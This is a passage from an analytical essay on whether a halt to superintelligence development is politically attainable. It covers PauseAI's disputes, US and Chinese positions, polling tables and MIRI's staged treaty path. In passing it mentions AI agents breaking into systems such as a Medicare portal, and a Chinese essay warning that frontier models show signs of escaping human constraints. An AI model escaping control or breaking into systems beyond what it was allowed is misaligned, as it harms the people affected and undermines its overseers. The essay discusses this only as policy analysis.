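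A commenter on the essay passed on a stronger version of this worry. Better-organised interests can direct the political will that public anger creates, so a movement against AI might end with a regulator that protects the leading companies from competitors. The example was the Interstate Commerce Commission, which the US government set up to control the railways and which critics say came to serve them. Another participant replied that even such a regulator would slow the race compared with no regulation. Da Rui answered that a movement with trained members and one precise demand is harder to redirect than an angry crowd. If so, PauseAI has reason to keep its demand for a treaty separate, even when it marches with others.

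### Whether confrontation helps

Moyer held that a successful movement needs four kinds of people: citizens who make a concern respectable, organisers who bring them together, reformers who work inside institutions, and rebels who force the subject onto the agenda. Da Rui and Fournes see PauseAI as the organisers and ControlAI and MIRI as reformers. They describe PauseAI's marches as a way to show how many people care rather than as acts of rebellion.

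PauseAI refuses to work with anyone it expects to encourage violence, and promises to publicly disown any group that does. It fears that one violent act by someone linked to it would destroy its legitimacy, which is a good reason for a strict rule. The rule is less clear about disruption that hurts nobody. In September 2026 a Pull the Plug activist interrupted a panel at a London technology event, according to Anadolu Agency's *Londra'daki yapay zeka etkinliğinde "yapay zeka insanlardan çalıyor" eylemi*. She shouted that people were afraid because they had heard of a 10% chance that AI would destroy everyone within a decade, then talked about drought and data centres. Pull the Plug calls itself non-violent, and PauseAI had marched with it seven months earlier.

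If Moyer is right, such people help PauseAI by making it look moderate and keeping the subject in the news. But they could also make officials less willing to meet anyone who campaigns against AI. Chenoweth and Stephan's comparison of armed and unarmed campaigns does not settle this, because it did not compare polite protesters with rude ones.

PauseAI has already lost some goodwill through disagreements over confrontation. Elmore publicly condemns people who work for AI companies or cooperate with them. In the comments on da Rui and Fournes's essay, one of her targets accused her of repeated personal attacks, including on people who work on AI safety in Washington. He said he would not give to PauseAI US while Elmore was associated with it, or to PauseAI Global while it kept the same name and did not accurately describe how closely the two groups were linked at the start. A PauseAI US employee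 defended her for telling people that it is wrong to join a company they think may destroy humanity. Another reader thought someone should say so, even if Elmore's style was not the best way to do it.

Another commenter wrote that the public will judge PauseAI and PauseAI US by each other's actions unless one of them changes its name, however often they say they are separate.

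## Whether a halt is politically attainable

Many people who accept that superintelligence could be dangerous think that campaigning for a halt wastes effort, because the governments that matter have strong reasons to refuse one. They point to the rivalry between the United States and China, the power of the AI industry and the poor prospects of bills like those of 2026. Some add that demanding a ban could prevent more modest safeguards.

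### Why governments might refuse

President Trump has resisted slowing AI down because he fears China would gain an advantage, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, Associated Press, 2026). Some Democrats share the worry. After Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a moratorium on new data centres in March, the Democratic senator John Fetterman labelled it "China First", according to BeInCrypto's *97% of Americans Want AI Regulated*.

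That moratorium would have bound only the United States. A treaty that also bound China would avoid Fetterman's charge, but Scher and colleagues, who wrote MIRI's draft agreement, admit that it gives up the American lead in AI, because companies in both countries would face the same limit on training and those behind could catch up to it. Scher and colleagues also expect each government to assume that the other is hiding chips, and accept that inspections could leak secrets.

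AI companies would lose most from a halt, and they have much better access to governments than the campaigners do, as the records of British ministers' meetings show. Mollenkamp reported in March, in *Data center moratorium pitched as counter to AI impacts*, that the Trump administration planned to back the industry over data centres. Scher and colleagues expect their proposed agreement to impose costs on financial markets as well, so investors with no opinion about superintelligence would probably oppose it too.

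The industry is less united than it was. The heads of all four leading AI companies now publicly call for a slowdown, and more than 1,300 of their employees have asked governments to make one possible, according to Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, the website of a campaign led by popular video creators. But companies that want to slow down together may still fight a ban. OpenAI's proposal for capability limits, for instance, assumes that companies will go on to build superintelligence.

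The bills are unlikely to pass. Alex Sobel's bill has no government backing, and British lawmakers often introduce such bills to raise awareness, as MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) noted the day before he presented it. In the United States, Mollenkamp judged that even the data centre moratorium was unlikely to advance while Republicans controlled Congress, and the ban on superintelligence would go much further.

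Senator Sanders cannot count on the Democrats either. In August, before he announced his ban, reporters asked likely candidates for the party's 2028 presidential nomination about his call to halt AI. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's chief of staff pointed to her data centre bill and declined to comment on the halt, and Representative Ro Khanna backed pausing data centres in three states, according to Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026). Both may have changed their positions since Jacob Coxon's resignation in September, but they are the two most left-wing of the likely candidates.

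People who prefer moderate rules worry that a campaign for a ban will draw attention away from such rules. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI and Lisa Thiergart, who dissented from MIRI's new strategy, both argued for more modest measures. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) concludes from a survey that most American voters want rules for deploying AI safely, rather than an outright ban or a free market. If that is right, campaigners are using up lawmakers' attention on the less popular policy, and companies can describe any new rule as a first step towards a ban.

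### Where governments stood in December 2026

Trump softened his language on AI during the autumn but still opposed strict regulation. In mid-September he dismissed the fear that AI would destroy humanity (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). On 4 October he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). A month later he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

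Campaigners can find one opening in these remarks. Trump will accept guardrails if China does not pull ahead, and an agreement that bound China equally would meet that condition, at least in theory. But guardrails are much less restrictive than a halt.

Chinese officials have described the danger more starkly. In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called its language the strongest on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The same month, China's economic planning agency promised to speed up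 AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026).

A government can hold these views and still want only to regulate AI, not halt its development. American officials may also suspect that any Chinese support for a shared limit is tactical, since a limit would help whichever country is behind. They could test China's sincerity by asking whether it would admit inspectors, because a government that only wanted to slow its rival would have little reason to open its own data centres to them.

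Britain's government refused to back Sobel's bill, and in October it proposed powers to inspect AI companies instead.

International statements also fall far short of a halt. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He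 can bring governments together but cannot compel them, and the United States and China, whose agreement matters most, had not signed even the weaker Paris Call.

Representative Greg Casar now hopes to pass a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement. It has better prospects than the full bill because some people in the industry, such as Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, share his concern. But AI already speeds up research at the leading companies. A ban strict enough to matter would change how they work today, so they would have strong reason to fight over its wording.

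### What Americans tell pollsters

The public is more worried than its leaders. In a late-September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The share was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans. The summer's break-ins seem to have changed opinion little, because Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share at 63% in February, though another 16% were not sure.

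In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of adults were also very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

Fewer pollsters have asked about a halt itself, and their results look contradictory. Common Dreams reported that 68% of likely voters, including 63% of Republicans, supported the plan from Senator Sanders and Casar in a poll by Data for Progress, a progressive firm. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports almost the same support for a temporary pause a year earlier. Yet in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), voters preferred safety standards to a ban by three to one.

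| Pollster | Sample | What people were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | 2,140 adults, 24–28 September 2026 | Whether AI in the US is developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Adults, published 30 September 2026 | Which of four options for the pace of AI development comes closest to their view | 47% slow down, 30% stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated |
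| Data for Progress | More than 1,300 likely voters, published 9 September 2026 | Support for pausing advanced AI and permanently banning superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Verasight | 1,509 adults, July–August 2025 | Support for a temporary pause on AI that outperforms humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations exist | 67% favour, 16% oppose |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters, 10–11 June 2026 | Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on systems more powerful than today's | 66% standards, 21% ban |
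| AI Policy Institute | The same voters | A temporary ban, or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |

The results conflict much less when one considers the alternatives each poll offered. A person who can only support or oppose a pause may support it as the nearest thing to caution. Verasight also introduced the idea as one that "some experts have proposed", without giving any argument against it. A ban wins easily when the only alternative is no regulation at all, but most people choose standards when they are available. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise concluded in its title that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

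The AI Policy Institute's question also favours standards, because it described them as measures against extreme risks, such as AI that creates bioweapons or evades human control. Anyone who believed that standards could prevent these things would have little reason to want a ban. MIRI's case for a halt is that nobody knows how to write standards that would keep a superintelligence under control. The survey therefore shows what voters choose if standards work, and campaigners would learn more from a question that told people experts disagree about whether they would.

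Of the same voters, 82% agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that it can be controlled. This is close to what campaigners asked for in the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence. Campaigners may therefore win more people by asking for proof of control first than by asking for a ban, even if nobody could supply the proof and the two demands had the same effect.

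People also differ about what they fear from AI. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% worried more about people using it to harm humanity, and 33% worried more about AI agents acting by themselves. Rules against misuse might satisfy many in the first group without slowing development of the most capable models.

### Why these majorities move few politicians

The best evidence that voters do not act on these fears comes from a survey of 3,008 registered voters by the American magazine *The Argument* in late May and early June 2026. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI as a top issue, which leaves about 2% who did both. Most of the 6% who prioritised AI must therefore have had other concerns,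 such as jobs.

The survey took place before the break-ins and Coxon's warning, so the 6% may have risen since. But the figure is awkward for MIRI. Scher and colleagues write that if people, including world leaders, understood the danger, the political will would follow, yet it had likely not followed for more than nine in ten of the voters who called extinction likely. A supporter of MIRI could reply that a survey answer doesn't show that a voter understands the danger, and that leaders, unlike most voters, have the power to act on what they learn.

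Answering a poll takes little effort, and most people have thought little about superintelligence, so some make up a view when asked. Voters have to choose among candidates who also differ on taxes, abortion and immigration, and those worried about superintelligence need a candidate to support on the issue. AP-NORC found that 23% trust the Democrats more on AI, 21% trust the Republicans more, and 39% trust neither. Ortutay and Sanders report that two thirds disapprove of Trump's handling of AI, but a politician cannot tell from that whether these people would reward anyone for a halt.

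Data centres show how public opposition can change policy. In August, 61% of adults opposed new ones in their area, 12 points more than in the spring, and New York and Texas had paused permits for large ones, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*. A treaty on training runs lacks the local ties of a data centre, which stands in a particular town, raises particular people's bills, and needs a permit that an official answerable to residents can refuse.

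Some campaigners hope that anger about data centres will carry over to AI itself. William Lawrence won a Democratic nomination for Congress in Michigan in August partly by appealing to fears about data centres, and a month later he also called for a pause on AI models, Common Dreams reported. This approach may have limits, because politicians may be able to satisfy much of the opposition to data centres without a ban. In the AI Policy Institute's figures, support for banning a local data centre fell from 57% to 38% when voters could instead choose one with mandatory safeguards.

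The issue could also become partisan, which would make a treaty much harder to reach. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals with this worry rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports another poll from that month, in which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The parties differ less on particular measures. The AI Policy Institute found gaps of only two to six points on its main safety questions.

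Campaigners know that private worry is not enough, so several are trying to make it visible across party lines. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) carries the names of trade unions, Christian organisations, a conservative family institute and progressive groups alongside ControlAI and PauseAI. Team Human, whose creators have more than 300 million subscribers between them, asks people to sign a call for a global slowdown and sends each signature to the signer's representative. The creators' reasons vary widely, so a representative who receives the signatures will not know which concern to act on. One creator signed because of the July break-in, another to protect the environment and a third to fight misinformation.

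### The reply that political will can appear suddenly

Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that the political will for their proposed agreement did not exist, and that they did not expect anyone to adopt it soon. In a May 2026 summary of the agreement, MIRI replied that this is often true of policies "right up until it suddenly isn't". It wrote that a crisis or near miss, a surge of popular support, or a better understanding of the danger among policymakers might change governments' minds.

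Governments sometimes change their minds quickly, and few people in early 2023 expected legislators to propose a ban on superintelligence within four years. But people remember sudden policy successes more readily than policies that never became attainable. Advocates of nuclear disarmament have waited since 1945 for the nuclear powers to give up their weapons. Past cases of rapid change show that a halt could become possible, but they don't show that it is likely.

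Relying on a crisis to create political will also fits poorly with the campaigners' forecast that clear warnings rarely come and that people misread the ones that do. If the forecast is right, MIRI can't count on a crisis and would have to depend on popular support and on briefing policymakers, which are slower. Its best defence is that crises, popular support and briefings work together, because a near miss has more effect on a government that already understands what it means.

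All three were present to some degree in 2026. Companies disclosed near misses, majorities in poll after poll were worried, and campaigners briefed hundreds of lawmakers. No government adopted a halt, but over the same months Trump went from calling the danger a hoax to conditionally accepting guardrails, and a leading journal of China's ruling party described the danger in terms that MIRI might have used. Those changes took weeks, which is some evidence that official positions can shift quickly, though these shifted towards supervision rather than a halt.

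Voters may also be less afraid of China than Trump is. About eight in ten told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government, while slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China. A president who wanted a deal could defend it to them as a way to keep AI under human control.

### From a hotline to a ban

Scher and colleagues describe a six-stage path to a treaty, based on how countries have reached arms control agreements in the past. They do not expect governments to move straight to a treaty, and they call the path a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation.

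The path starts with a joint declaration by the American and Chinese leaders. They would rule out certain uses of AI, promise not to be the first to use it for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and similar targets, and begin tracking chips and studying verification. The two governments could build on their 2024 agreement restricting AI control over nuclear weapons. A declaration would demand little of either government, so it is the most likely step, but it could collapse over the first apparent breach. If an AI agent like the one that entered the Australian Medicare portal broke into a Chinese power company, China would have to decide whether the United States had broken its promise or an American company had lost control of its software.

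Secure lines between senior officials come next. Each government would also confidentially tell the other every year what its most consequential AI systems can do and where the data centres are, but would not share weights or algorithms. It would also give notice of very large training runs. Each government would need to know what its own companies are doing, and the Medicare case showed how late it may find out. Disclosure could also backfire, because a government that learned it was a year behind might speed up, and a list of data centres would help anyone planning an attack. Neither side can yet check the other's figures.

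The path is most likely to fail at the third stage, when the two countries would negotiate binding limits on training, the movement of chips to monitored sites and the restrictions on research, and test their inspection methods on each other. The earlier steps require little of either government and leave both free to keep racing, but this one requires them to stop. Scher and colleagues include no intermediate step in which training slows down before it halts, so the largest concession comes all at once. The kind of verified slowdown that Plan A's supporters want would provide that step and let the two countries practise inspection while companies still had something to gain, but MIRI rejects it as too dangerous.

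If the negotiators succeeded, the agreement would take effect in the fourth stage. A treaty would need the approval of two thirds of the US Senate, so 34 of its 100 members could block it. The president could make an executive agreement without the Senate, but the next president could abandon it just as easily. Other countries would also have to join or face sanctions. The remaining stages cover research on alignment and the social effects of AI, and then building a safe superintelligence. During these stages, the danger would be that one of the two governments refused to end the halt, or lost patience and withdrew.

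The path may also be too slow for the treaty it leads to. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 and signed their first treaty limiting missile defences nine years later. Even if American and Chinese diplomats did the same work in three years, the limit on unmonitored clusters would have to be below one H100-equivalent to have the effect that the proposed limit would have today. AI might also have automated AI research by then, which the agreement is meant to prevent. OpenAI released Astra on the day in September that Senator Sanders announced his ban. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to count as AGI, Axios reported.

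Governments could shorten the path to a halt by starting preparations now. Scher and colleagues separately recommend immediate steps: hotlines, tracking of AI chips, regular confidential briefings of officials by AI companies, and research into the trigger points for stronger measures. People who reject a halt could support all of these steps, and governments that had taken them could move faster after a shock.

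### Unlikely soon and impossible

The evidence suggests that a halt is very unlikely in the next two years. Until Trump's term ends in January 2029, an American ban needs his signature or two thirds of both houses of Congress, and he would have to negotiate any treaty. He could change his mind, but nothing he said that autumn suggests that he would stop frontier development. Britain's government also opposes a ban.

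To show that a halt is impossible, critics would need some reason to think that no accident, election or change of opinion could ever bring the United States and China to prefer a shared limit to a race. The United States and the Soviet Union limited weapons that each thought vital to its survival, despite deep distrust. AI is harder to count than missiles and more useful in peacetime, which makes agreement less likely, but the American and Chinese governments have both begun to describe it as something that could go badly wrong for them.

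Whether the difference matters depends on how much time is left. In 2023, the median forecast of MIRI's researchers was that AGI would arrive in about 2032, in which case a halt agreed in 2029 or 2030 would come just in time. Plan A puts superintelligence at about 2030 on the present course, so by its forecast a delay until a new American president took office would use up most of the time available. Someone who expects superintelligence in the 2040s can treat today's politics as a temporary obstacle. The people most alarmed about AI therefore have the most reason both to fear that a halt will come too late and to campaign for one now.

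### If the campaigns won only weaker rules

Campaigns often win less than they ask for. In the small model of waiting for a warning, an early campaign made a later response more likely to work, even with the pessimistic numbers. An immediate halt with no later chance to act would need about a one-in-three chance of holding to do as well as that. On those assumptions, a campaign can be worthwhile even if it has almost no chance of winning its main demand.

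Rules weaker than a halt vary widely in how much they help. A duty to report incidents quickly makes a warning easier to recognise, and a register of chips helps governments act on it. A safety test that companies pass and then forget does neither. It could do harm if lawmakers decided that they had dealt with the problem, and some of ControlAI's British signatories might decide this.

So far there is little sign that demanding a ban has blocked any safeguard. Britain's government rejected the ban and proposed inspections the following month. According to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), the Democratic US senator Chris Van Hollen responded to the September alarm by calling for mandatory safeguards and a testing regime, and wanted to "pump the brakes" until rules were in place. A call for a ban may make such proposals look moderate, but the break-ins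 and Coxon's resignation could explain them just as well. Three months is also too short for any bill to have failed because of the campaign.

The campaigns would do more damage if they opposed half-measures, but they mostly don't. MIRI welcomed Representative Brad Sherman's modest bill, and PauseAI US campaigns for state and federal safeguards as well as a treaty. Their critics' warning would apply with more force if Congress came close to passing mandatory testing and the campaigners told their supporters to hold out for a ban. They could then lose both, and the supporters most convinced by MIRI's argument would find it hardest to accept testing alone.
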